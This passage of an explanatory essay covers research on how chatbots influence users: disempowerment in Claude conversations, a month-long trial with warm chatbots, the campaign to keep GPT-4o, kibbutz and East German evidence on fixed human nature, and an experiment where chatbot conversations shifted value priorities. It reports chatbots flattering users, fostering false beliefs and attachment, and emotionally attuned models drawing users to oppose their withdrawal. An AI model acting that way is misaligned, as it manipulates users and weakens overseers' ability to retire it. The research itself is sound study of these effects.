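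The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something that seemed to go against their values, most often sending a message Claude had drafted. Some came back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and users who regretted taking a chatbot's advice may not have come back to say so.

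### Which harms users noticed

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds.

The pattern changed when harm had visibly occurred. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Where users had adopted a false belief, however, ratings were above average, and most of these users still held the belief. User approval can therefore help a developer detect influence that people have noticed and resent, but not false beliefs, because the people who hold them think the conversation went well.

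A developer that trained on raw ratings would risk encouraging such conversations. The team tested a standard Anthropic preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to lead Claude to take over someone's judgement. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so the preference model neither encouraged nor prevented the behaviour.

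Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

All the data come from Anthropic's own product. Sharma and McCain worked at the company, and its models did the rating. Their two co-authors worked elsewhere and had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team included people with reason to take the problem seriously. The team published its rating instructions, which would let another company repeat the study on its own chatbot. But outsiders can't check the original transcripts, and the results can't be applied to GPT-4o, which had a different personality and different users.

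### Wanting more and liking it less

A thumbs-up records how someone feels after one reply or conversation, while attachment builds over weeks and can change independently of enjoyment. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can check their phone more often every month while enjoying it less.

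*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with companion-like AI. The study recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and confiding in them. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant was randomly assigned one version and, separately, either personal matters or British politics to discuss with it.

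After one conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more of that change came from people getting used to the cold versions than from the warm ones losing some of their appeal. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with a warm version scored 6 points higher on average than those with a cold one. Sadness increased over the month for everyone, and faster with the warm versions, mostly in the final week when participants were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the chatbot understood them declined, also faster with the warm versions. People with a warm version also became more inclined to seek AI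 companionship in future.

Growing attachment is not a bad sign by itself, and excitement fades in good marriages too. But Kirk and colleagues argue that in a healthy relationship, a growing sense of connection makes up for the fading excitement. They report no such growth in connection, and no detectable benefit to people's mental or social health from four weeks of use.

These average effects are small, and most of them compare warm chatbots with unusually cold ones. Ordinary commercial models fall in between. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than Llama's default, and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. Participants liked moderately warm versions best and grew most attached to them, so developers who follow user ratings may well end up making moderately warm models.

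Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a warm personality did. A colder model might therefore do less than hoped to prevent dependence if people keep bringing it their problems. A third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial, and about two-thirds of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

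### What the GPT-4o campaigners were defending

The campaigners may have known what they were losing, whether that was a tool they had spent months learning to get good drafts from or, for someone with few friends, a patient listener. The fact that the product had created their preference does not count against this explanation. People who mourn a dog had no wish for that particular dog before they met it, and Garry in the first section came to love poetry only by reading some. If this is right, the campaign shows the check on disruption working, because customers told a company that its new product was worse and the company listened for a while.

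The other possibility is that GPT-4o made users attached to it, and their attachment then helped protect it from withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen through cultural selection, without the model intending it. A company will find it harder to withdraw a model that people are attached to, so such models will tend to stay in use for longer, whether or not they benefit their users.

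The campaigners' posts can't settle the matter, because people grieve for bad habits as well as good things. The same paper suggests that attachment theory supports reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about what the new models could do. That reading seems too quick, given how many people complained about the effect on their work or about losing a choice. The paper's title also states that empathy is not what changed between the models, which would complicate the users' own account of the newer ones as cold and soulless. If the title is right, some campaigners may have been missing a familiar style.

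The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the second possibility some support, because it shows that randomly assigned exposure to a warm chatbot can make people want more of it without making them better off. But its participants were ordinary adults who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day as part of a study. An average benefit near zero is compatible with a large benefit to a few isolated people, whom one would expect to find in a campaign to save a chatbot.

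OpenAI could have run a better test at little expense. It could have retired GPT-4o for a randomly chosen half of its remaining users in February and for the rest in May, and asked both groups about their sleep, loneliness, work and time spent with other people. If the first group had become worse off and stayed that way, that would show they had lost something valuable. If they had been distressed for two weeks and then fully recovered, that would suggest the attachment had mostly made them want to keep the model, without otherwise benefiting them. Almost everyone, including people who love the model, would care about these outcomes, so this test would avoid much of the reflexivity problem.

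Researchers could also show campaigners unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and from newer models. If the campaigners had no preference, they were probably attached to a name or a shared history. If they preferred GPT-4o's replies, that still wouldn't show that the model was good for them, because people also choose flattering replies in such comparisons. The researchers could then point out which replies had praised bad work or taken the wrong side in a quarrel, and ask again. Like the nurse with the forged inspection report, someone who valued the praise because they thought it was deserved should then want it less.

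Asking former users a year later how they feel would be subject to the reflexivity problem. But if many of them still missed the model after a year with nothing to reinforce the attachment, that would be informative.

Until somebody does this work, the most plausible guess is that each account is true of some people, and that both are true of others. The case is only partly reassuring. OpenAI withdrew a model that some of its customers loved, but it justified the decision by how few people still chose GPT-4o and by improvements to newer models, without arguing that the attachment was harmful. If most subscribers had preferred GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep it, because it relies on subscriptions.

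### Limits that do not depend on approval

Laws can restrict an influence even when the people under it are content. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques whose purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm, with no exception for satisfied users. But manipulative techniques are covered only if they are "purposefully" manipulative, and it's unclear whether that includes flattery that emerged from training on thumbs-up ratings.

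China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, target attachment more directly. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited companies from designing such services to replace social contact or make users dependent, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

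## The kibbutz and divided Germany as tests of a fixed human nature

Laws against manipulative or addictive AI would matter less if human nature kept people's wants from changing much. The experiments described so far can't show whether it does, because none exposed people to an influence for more than about seven weeks. Two attempts to change what people want lasted much longer. In Israel's kibbutzim, which are self-governing communal settlements, the community raised the children for most of the twentieth century. In East Germany, a communist state controlled the schools, the press and most of the economy for four decades.

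### Where the fixed-nature view comes from

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the view its best-known image in *On Human Nature* (1978) when he wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash." He thought the leash was very long, but that a society's values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. In a later passage that opens the book chapter *Human Sociobiology*, he defined human nature as inherited regularities in how minds develop that bias cultural evolution in one direction rather than another.

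Inherited biases influence people's values without strictly limiting them. If new values led people to have no children, natural selection would eventually work against whatever made people receptive to those values. But that would take many generations, and AI might reshape a culture within one. To constrain AI's influence, inherited biases have to affect people alive now, by making some ways of living feel wrong or unpleasant.

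The philosopher Holmes Rolston, in *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, doubts that genes can constrain culture at all. He argues that evolution favoured people who could learn from whatever culture they were born into, which required looser genetic control of behaviour. He quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who held that genes ensure that people can acquire a culture but do not determine which one. Rolston accepts that people inherit some dispositions, such as protecting their children and fearing snakes, but he thinks they can examine these and choose to offset them.

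The anthropologist Donald Brown looked for what all known societies have in common. His list, *Human Universals*, has hundreds of entries, including attachment, a preference for one's own children and close kin, a concept of fairness, property, resistance to dominance and a taste for sweets. Women also do more of the direct childcare everywhere.

A universal habit isn't necessarily a fixed one, though. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), Brown explains that some universals, such as cooking, are probably ancient inventions that spread because they were useful. He also warns that nobody has studied every society and that most of the sampling has not been rigorous. He attributes the wide differences between cultures to the endless ways people can pursue a small number of shared goals, such as eating and finding a mate.

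In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that human nature has given "a stable continuity to our experience as a species" and that it limits which political regimes are possible. He thinks communism failed because it ignored people's natural inclination to favour their kin and keep private property. But he wrote the book as a warning that biotechnology could change human nature, and politics along with it.

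### What human nature would have to do

It is easy to find something in human nature that AI can't change. No chatbot will talk anyone out of needing sleep. For human nature to work as a limit on AI's influence, more has to be true:

- Some wants must hold up against conversation, entertainment and control over what people see, even if these continue for decades.
- Those wants must lead people to act, for instance by refusing a product or voting against a policy, and people must have the power to do so.
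- They must bear on the changes that matter. A universal taste for sweets does nothing to protect elections.
- People must act before the change becomes too hard to undo.

Supporters of the fixed-nature view often point to the kibbutz, because its founders tried to change something as basic as the tie between parents and children.

### Children's houses

The kibbutz founders were young Jews from Eastern Europe who wanted a socialist society without the patriarchal families they had grown up in. According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), they hoped collective child-rearing would free women to work alongside men, turn fathers from authority figures into carers, and teach children to put the group first. It also kept children safe in the poor, remote early settlements, where they lived in the only brick building while the adults slept in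 tents.

Kibbutz children ate, bathed, played and slept in a children's house, where trained caregivers looked after them. The children spent time with their parents in the afternoon and evening. At night, two watchwomen listened over intercoms and made rounds of all the children under 12. The watchwomen changed every week, so a baby who woke frightened might see someone it barely knew. In a sample of 183 societies from around the world, none had infants sleep away from their parents.

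The system weakened gradually. A few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home, and doubts about communal sleeping arose elsewhere in the 1950s. Maternity leave lengthened from six weeks to three or four months, and from the 1970s newborns spent it at home with their mothers. The movement to bring older children home grew in the 1960s and 1970s and sped up in the 1980s. By the time Aviezer and colleagues wrote, only 3 of 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping. When members of Baram voted to end it, the South China Morning Post article *Kibbutz children go home to parents* called the kibbutz the last hardcore bastion of communal ideology. Peled's *Bringing the Children Home* quotes an estimate that the whole way of life lasted 80 to 90 years.

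Women led the campaign for home sleeping, even though the system it challenged was meant to liberate them. The anthropologist Melford Spiro had studied a kibbutz in 1951, expecting to see a new culture produce a new human nature. When he returned in 1975, he found that women who had grown up there had undone much of the founders' revolution in family life and sex roles. He concluded in *Gender and Culture* (1979) that he had instead been watching human nature shape culture.

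Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher reached a similar conclusion in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), using records on about 34,000 people. Women worked mostly in childcare, teaching, kitchens and laundries, and the division of labour between the sexes had grown sharper over time. Tiger and Shepher thought that women wanted more time with their children because of an inborn attraction between mother and child.

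### Babies who slept apart from their parents

Adults who vote for home sleeping may be following a fashion, but one-year-olds are too young to have political views. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 who slept at home. All were 14 to 22 months old and spent their days in similar infants' houses.

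The researchers used a standard test called the Strange Situation, in which a mother leaves her child twice for three minutes and observers watch what the child does when she returns. A securely attached child may be upset but soon calms down. An ambivalent child reaches for its mother and resists her at the same time, and an avoidant child keeps away from her.

| | Communal sleeping | Home sleeping |
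|---|---|---|
| Secure | 11 (48%) | 20 (80%) |
| Insecure, almost all ambivalent | 12 (52%) | 5 (20%) |
| Avoidant | 0 | 0 |

A newer scoring system has an extra category for children who show no consistent way of coping. Under that system, 26 per cent of the communal group and 60 per cent of the home group counted as secure.

The researchers could not assign families at random, but the two groups of children were similar in temperament, in the quality of their daytime care and in how their mothers played with them. Between eight months and two years later, every kibbutz in the communal group voted to end communal sleeping, and many had been waiting for the money to enlarge family homes. So the two groups of parents probably didn't differ much in what they wanted for their children. The main weakness is the small sample, which gives the gap of 32 percentage points a rough 95 per cent confidence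 interval of 6 to 58.

Aviezer and colleagues describe sleep studies that support the same conclusion. In one, children aged one to six slept more soundly after they moved into their parents' homes, although many of the homes were overcrowded. Broken sleep is a useful measure because it is unwelcome under almost any set of values.

The children in the communal houses had never known anything else, and everyone around them treated the arrangement as normal. Many of them were still insecure, which suggests that small children need a familiar adult at night and that culture doesn't easily remove the need. But the harm was limited. About half of the communal infants were secure on the older scoring, and researchers generally found that kibbutz children grew into healthy, capable adults. In one study, people interviewed 20 years after they were first tested resembled adults from a less communal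 type of village in education, achievement and marriage, though they seemed less able to form intimate friendships. The practice lasted a long time, as one that does only moderate harm can.

### Other reasons the kibbutzim changed

The timing depended partly on money, because kibbutzim could not bring children home until they had rooms for them, and growing prosperity paid for better houses. But prosperity doesn't explain why members chose to spend the money on children's bedrooms. In the 1980s, many kibbutzim took on heavy debts to enlarge family homes even though they were already in serious economic trouble.

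Outside ideas also influenced kibbutz child-rearing. Kibbutz educators at first drew on psychoanalysis, which they read as a warning about the harm parents could do. After the Second World War, John Bowlby and René Spitz persuaded many experts that separating young children from their mothers was the greater danger, and kibbutzim changed their practice accordingly. Meanwhile, the founders' ideology was fading among their children. Ofra Yechieli, who grew up in the children's house at Baram, told The Independent, in *It worked, but there's simply less idealism around now*, that the system had worked for her. She was sad to see it go but thought its end was inevitable.

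Kibbutz members were a small minority in a country where nearly everyone else lived in ordinary families. If people gradually adopt their neighbours' habits, kibbutzim would have ended up having children sleep at home whether or not human nature favoured it. A whole society that raised its children communally, with no neighbours to imitate, would be a stronger test, but no such society has ever existed.

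Members were also free to leave, and some families did so in the difficult early years. To keep its young parents, a settlement has to offer them something close to what they could get elsewhere. But the people who disliked communal life most were probably the most likely to leave, so the votes to end communal sleeping came from relatively committed members. This makes the votes stronger evidence of a persistent want. Because members could leave, we can learn little from the case about influences that people can't escape.

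The evidence on sex roles is weaker, because the founders never completed the experiment. Sylvie Fogiel-Bijaoui, writing for the Jewish Women's Archive, says that women in the earliest settlements had moved into farming by 1914, but men only occasionally washed dishes and cleaned floors. Men did not become caregivers later, and women even did the night watch. Aviezer and colleagues report that many women were frustrated with the jobs open to them and put their energy into motherhood. Women choosing between caring for their own children and working in the communal laundry could reasonably do this without an inborn preference for motherhood.

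In a later paper, *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van IJzendoorn call communal sleeping "predestined to end," which is easier to say in hindsight. Even if human nature doomed the practice, several generations grew up under it, and nobody could have used the fixed-nature view to predict whether it would last ten years or a hundred.

Parents' approval can't settle the question, because of the reflexivity problem. Most parents were satisfied with home sleeping once they had it, including many who had opposed it. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* describes a survey of 40 kibbutz fathers in which only seven preferred communal sleeping, all of them over 50. Both findings could arise because people generally come to like the arrangement they live with. The infants' behaviour is better evidence,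 and it supports a narrower claim than Spiro's or Tiger and Shepher's: small children's need for familiar company at night is hard to change.

### Four decades of East German rule

After 1945, Germans who had shared a language and a government lived under two very different systems until reunification in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used this division to test whether living under communism had changed how much people wanted the state to do.

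Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a large German survey that asked, in both 1997 and 2002, who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill or old. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even after accounting for differences in income and other circumstances. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

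Part of the gap may reflect beliefs, since East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how well people do in life. Someone who believes that will want more public support even if they care no more about equality than a West German does.

The gap narrowed between the two surveys. About a third of the narrowing came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest from individuals changing their views. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would almost disappear in one to two generations (20 to 40 years), or between 2022 and 2042 if counted from 2002. The estimate is rough because it depends on a five-year trend continuing for decades.

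Later research found that some attitudes converged and others did not. In *Policy feedback, generational replacement, and attitudes to state intervention* (2010), the sociologist Stefan Svallfors compared surveys from 1990 to 2006 and found that eastern views on the role of government had moved closer to western ones. But in *Political regimes and the family* (2012), Stefan Bauernschuster and Helmut Rainer found that people in the east still held more egalitarian views about women's roles, and that the gap had not narrowed since reunification and might even have grown. East Germany had encouraged mothers to take jobs, whereas West German policy had discouraged them from working full time.

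However, communist rule was not the only difference between East and West Germany. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two regions already differed before the war, including in how many women worked and how people voted. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who disliked communism were presumably more likely to go, which would have left a population friendlier to it. This could explain some of the larger gap among older people, who had been old enough to choose whether to leave.

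Migration before 1961 can't easily explain why individuals changed their views between 1997 and 2002. The most natural explanation is that people's political preferences adapt to the system they live under, and keep adapting when it changes. If so, East Germans after 1990 were adapting to a country whose laws, parties and employers were mostly western. That was not a return to human nature either, because the West German preferences they moved towards had themselves been shaped by history.

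### Which preferences came back

| Preference or practice | Pressure on it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Children sleeping near their parents | Communal houses for most of the twentieth century | Returned in almost every kibbutz |
| Looking after small children at home during the day | The same | Group care continued |
| Women doing most of the childcare in kibbutzim | An ideal of equality, never fully tried | Persisted throughout |
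| Wanting the state to provide security | Four decades of East German rule | Slowly moved towards western views |
| Approval of working mothers | Four decades of East German rule | Remained higher in the east |

The first two rows show that the resistance was specific to nights. Kibbutz parents who wanted their children at home at night still left them in the infants' house for about nine hours a day, six days a week, from the age of three or four months. The kibbutz and East Germany also suggest different conclusions about sex roles. If women's wish to stay with their children were as strong as Tiger and Shepher thought, one would expect approval of working mothers to have fallen quickly in eastern Germany after 1990. Perhaps mothers everywhere want their children close by but are flexible about the working day.

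Most of the preferences that resisted change would not limit AI. Parents would probably refuse a service that took their toddlers away every night, but there is no reason to expect them to refuse an AI tutor or a talking toy that reads bedtime stories, since these leave the child at home. A vote on restricting AI companies would depend on how much people want the state to intervene in the economy, and in Germany that preference seems to have changed with the political system. Here the evidence supports Hanson's view that human culture makes people pliable.

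Brown's list also includes resistance to the abuse of power, which would be more useful, and East Germany offers some evidence of it. The state had to build a wall to stop people from leaving, and in 1989 crowds of its citizens demanded free elections and the right to travel. Forty years of official teaching had made many of them more supportive of public welfare, but it had not made them content to be locked in. But a closed border is easy to resent, and an AI companion that people enjoy is much less like East Germany than like the society in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, which is kept orderly by pleasure. Fukuyama found that novel more troubling than George Orwell's *1984* because nobody in it is obviously hurt.

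Resistance also took about 40 years to get from the first open doubts about communal sleeping to its near-total abandonment. *Discontent from Within* finds frustration with the sidelining of the family in children's books that kibbutz authors wrote while the practice was still the rule. Members could also vote on whether to end it and pay for the extra bedrooms. If AI had already reduced people's income and political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the same discontent might achieve much less.

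### Fixed drives make reliable targets

Even a drive that never changes may offer little protection, because anyone who knows about it can exploit it. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and a colleague demonstrated this in herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looked nothing like a gull. Biologists call such a rod a supernormal stimulus, an artificial signal that triggers a stronger response than the natural one.

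People respond to exaggerated signals too. Brown compares epidemic obesity where processed food is abundant to the bizarre behaviour of animals in zoos. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, and soft drink companies can rely on it because people can't easily lose it. Brown also suggests that modern nationalism may be an overgrown form of a loyalty that for thousands of years applied only to small groups.

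AI could do the same with the need for company. In the month-long trial described earlier, people became more attached to a warm chatbot without any detectable benefit to their social or mental health. A company can profit from a permanent need without changing human nature, especially if its product relieves the need briefly but doesn't satisfy it. So a fixed nature can make people easier to influence, and they may mistake that influence for their own free choice.

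Defenders of the fixed-nature view can reply that exploiting a drive is different from changing it, and that an unmet need gives people a reason to object. Obese people still want to be healthy, and many of them try hard to lose weight. People whose AI companions left them lonely would still want company.

Fixed human needs help people notice harm more than they help prevent it. People have known for decades that processed food is making them fat, and obesity is still common. They feel a craving immediately, but the damage builds up over years, so they can regret the result and still reach for the same product. People can also feel an unmet need without knowing its cause, so a lonely person may conclude that they need a better companion app.

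### If biology becomes editable

The fixed-nature view also assumes that human biology will stay as it is, but Wilson thought it could change. *Thoughts on E.O. Wilson's On Human Nature* (2020) quotes him as writing, "The human species can change its own nature. What will it choose?" He was thinking of genetic engineering, cloning and eugenics.

Some people who write about AI alignment have turned this into an argument about AI. In steps, it goes like this:

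1. The inherited part of human values is roughly the same in everyone and hardly changes, and it keeps the cultural part from drifting too far.
2. AI systems far more capable than people could speed up genetic engineering, drug design and devices that connect to the brain.
3. These technologies could change the inherited part as well.
4. AI systems built to serve people's wishes would follow those wishes as they changed, while also helping to change them.
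5. A majority could therefore approve every step and still end up with values that the people who started the process would have rejected.

This is the reflexivity problem again. Unchanging needs might have interrupted it, but a drug could remove even the need for company.

*Human Nature is Here to Stay*, an essay in The New Atlantis, replies that both enthusiasts and critics exaggerate what biotechnology can do, because evolution has made human bodies, brains and desires so complex that they resist technological manipulation. This argument seems strong for genes, since a trait like sociability probably depends on a great many genes that also do other things, so editing it would be difficult and risky. It is less convincing for drugs, which can change a desire without anyone fully understanding how the desire works. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, already reduces hunger, one of the most basic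 human drives, in many people. Powerful AI would also weaken any argument that relies on the science being hard.

Fukuyama's answer is to regulate biotechnology. In a 2002 talk about his book, he said societies should steer it towards therapy and away from redesigning people, which he said earlier generations had tried and found "costly and ineffective." He points out that governments already restrict biological weapons and experiments on human subjects, so they can control a technology when they choose to. But voters would have to support the rules and keep supporting them, and the German evidence suggests that such preferences can change within a generation.

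How reversible a change is may matter more than whether it is biological. A person who dislikes what a drug does to their wants can usually stop taking it and compare the two states, unless the drug has also removed the wish to stop. East Germans could reconsider their views after 1990, and kibbutz members could bring their children home. Someone born with an edited need for company could not undo the edit, and might pass it on to their children. That is a good reason to regulate inherited changes more strictly than drugs, even if inherited changes are further off.

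## An experiment in which ten minutes with a chatbot shifted value priorities

East Germany's government had forty years to change what its citizens wanted. A conversation with a chatbot usually lasts minutes, but people often have one just before they make a decision. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such a conversation changes people's value priorities, which the chatbot experiments described so far did not measure. The conversations changed participants' priorities even though the researchers had told the models not to recommend anything. One task later, the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

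### Schwartz's circle of values

The experiment relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who lists ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence (looking after the people close to you). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as power and benevolence, on opposite sides. Russo, Danioni and colleagues explain in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (2022) that people in many cultures recognise the same values and see similar relationships between them, but differ substantially in how they rank them.

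The circle has four regions:

- Openness to change covers independence, novelty and, in this study, pleasure.
- Self-enhancement covers success, status and power.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature.

Schwartz describes the first two as having a personal focus and the last two as having a social focus. For the nurse, taking the better-paid job in Bristol would serve self-enhancement, while being near her father in Leeds would serve self-transcendence.

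To measure priorities, researchers show people short portraits of imaginary characters and ask how similar they are to each one, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) quotes a portrait that begins, "Being very successful is important to her." Some people give high marks to almost everything, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average answer from their score for each group of values.

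Suppose the nurse rates 19 portraits before and after an evening with a chatbot. The second time, she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and keeps her other ratings the same.

| Group of values | Portraits | Average before | Priority before | Average after | Priority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3.0 | −1.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
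| Conservation | 5 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 4.6 | +0.60 | 4.6 | +0.44 |

The other two portraits, on public image and humility, count only towards her overall average. She gives both a 4, so that average rises from 4.00 to 4.16. She cares about other people as much as before, but self-transcendence loses priority because its lead over her other values has shrunk.

Her personal-focus score is the average of her seven personal answers minus the average of her ten social ones. It goes from −0.73 to −0.30, a rise of 0.43 points. (Subtracting the overall average makes no difference to this score, because it comes off both sides.)

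### Three dilemmas in half an hour

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 American adults online for a session that typically took 29 minutes. Each participant read three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. After each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and then rated a different set of 19 portraits. In one dilemma, which resembled the nurse's, the poster is deciding whether to take a more senior, better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner likes living. In another, an 18-year-old's stepfather wants him to study law instead of becoming a personal trainer. In the third, a 23-year-old who helps pay the rent and cares for a younger sibling at home has signed a lease two hours away.

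Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the second, the researchers randomly split participants into four groups of 50. Three of the groups each discussed it with a different model (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash), without knowing which one it was. All three models had the same instructions, which mentioned no values and described a "thinking partner" that helps people reason, "never telling them what to recommend". Each conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

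The control group instead read a fixed text of about 350 words that combined the same three models' summaries of the considerations already in the post. This comparison is stricter than one with people who saw no AI output. Participants knew that the study was about advice and AI, but not that the researchers were looking for changes in their values.

### A shift towards success and status

All four groups began with a slight social focus. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved towards a personal focus compared with the control group.

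| Model | Shift in points | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The average shift with ChatGPT was the same as the nurse's, equivalent to one extra point on each of three portraits. If scores follow a bell curve, effects of this size would put between 64 and 70 per cent of a chatbot group above the control group's average. The differences between the three models were too small to distinguish from chance.

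Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the value placed on success and status, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the control group. Self-transcendence lost priority largely for the same reason it did for the nurse, which is that people's average answer to all the portraits went up. Their actual answers about caring for others fell by at most 0.2 points.

By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

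Nobody knows why the shift went towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues suspect that bias in the models caused it, because earlier research found that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western countries, where people give more weight to personal goals. But the researchers did not report whether the models' replies emphasised careers and success. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words. Spending that extra time talking to a friend or writing alone might have had the same effect, in which case the result would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

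### Opinions of the models, and whether people became more alike

Participants rated the models on seven measures, including trust, intelligence, likeability and the quality of their replies. The ratings were favourable, but together they explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people's priorities shifted, an amount that could have arisen by chance. With 150 people in the chatbot groups, the study could have missed a weak link between the ratings and the shifts. Still, a developer could not have used these ratings to find the people whose priorities had shifted, just as approval ratings did not reveal false beliefs in conversations with Claude.

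Participants' advice picked up some of their chatbot's wording, though they hardly ever copied whole phrases. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its vocabulary with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. Because the conversations differed, the advice did not become detectably more alike across participants.

People became more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values, so fewer people rated some values far above others or all of them about the same, but they did not converge on the same ranking. This narrowing appeared only at the third dilemma, after the average shift had gone, and partly because the control group became more varied. It would be worth checking in another sample before building a theory on it.

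A society can therefore shift in one direction while its members remain as different from each other as before. Sahoo's proposed index of human influence on culture would track the diversity of AI output, but that measure alone could miss such a shift.

### How stable values are over the years

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. It compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and end, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.70. It was lowest in the youngest generation, at 0.51.

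They also checked whether people who cared more than others about a particular value still did so later. The correlation between earlier and later answers averaged 0.53 from 2008 to 2009 and 0.44 over the full 12 years, so most of the mismatch appeared within a year. The most likely explanation is that each answer combines a stable priority with passing influences, such as mood, a recent argument or a careless reading of the question. A conversation with a chatbot could be another passing influence.

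Values change slowly in adulthood. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German surveys, one of peace activists over 18 years and one of the general population over 26 years, and found that all four groups of values changed up to about age 40. As people aged, they gave more weight to self-transcendence and conservation and less to self-enhancement, which is roughly the opposite of the shift in the chatbot experiment.

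Genes account for some of the differences in people's values. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that, in most studies and for most values, identical twins were more similar than fraternal twins, who share fewer genes. But experience also matters. The blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) quotes a study of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, in which experiences that family members do not share were the largest source of differences.

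Neither kind of evidence rules out a shift that affects everyone. If every Dutch adult had moved the same distance towards personal focus, the correlations between people's positions would not have changed. Height is also strongly heritable, yet average height has risen a great deal in many countries.

### Earlier attempts to change values

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, most of them with university students. The effects were typically small to medium, like the chatbot's. In one experiment, showing students in China ten pictures associated with Western culture raised their personal-focus values by a d of 0.40, and showing Chinese pictures raised social-focus values by 0.43. Ten minutes with a chatbot had about as large an effect. The review probably overstates how easily values move, because journals are less likely to publish experiments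 that fail to change them.

Very few of these experiments followed up with participants. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which tested a 30-minute programme designed to make students value benevolence more. Students read evidence that helping others is common and beneficial, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. They still valued benevolence more at least four weeks later. Russo and colleagues put the effect at 0.53 just after the programme and 0.43 after four weeks.

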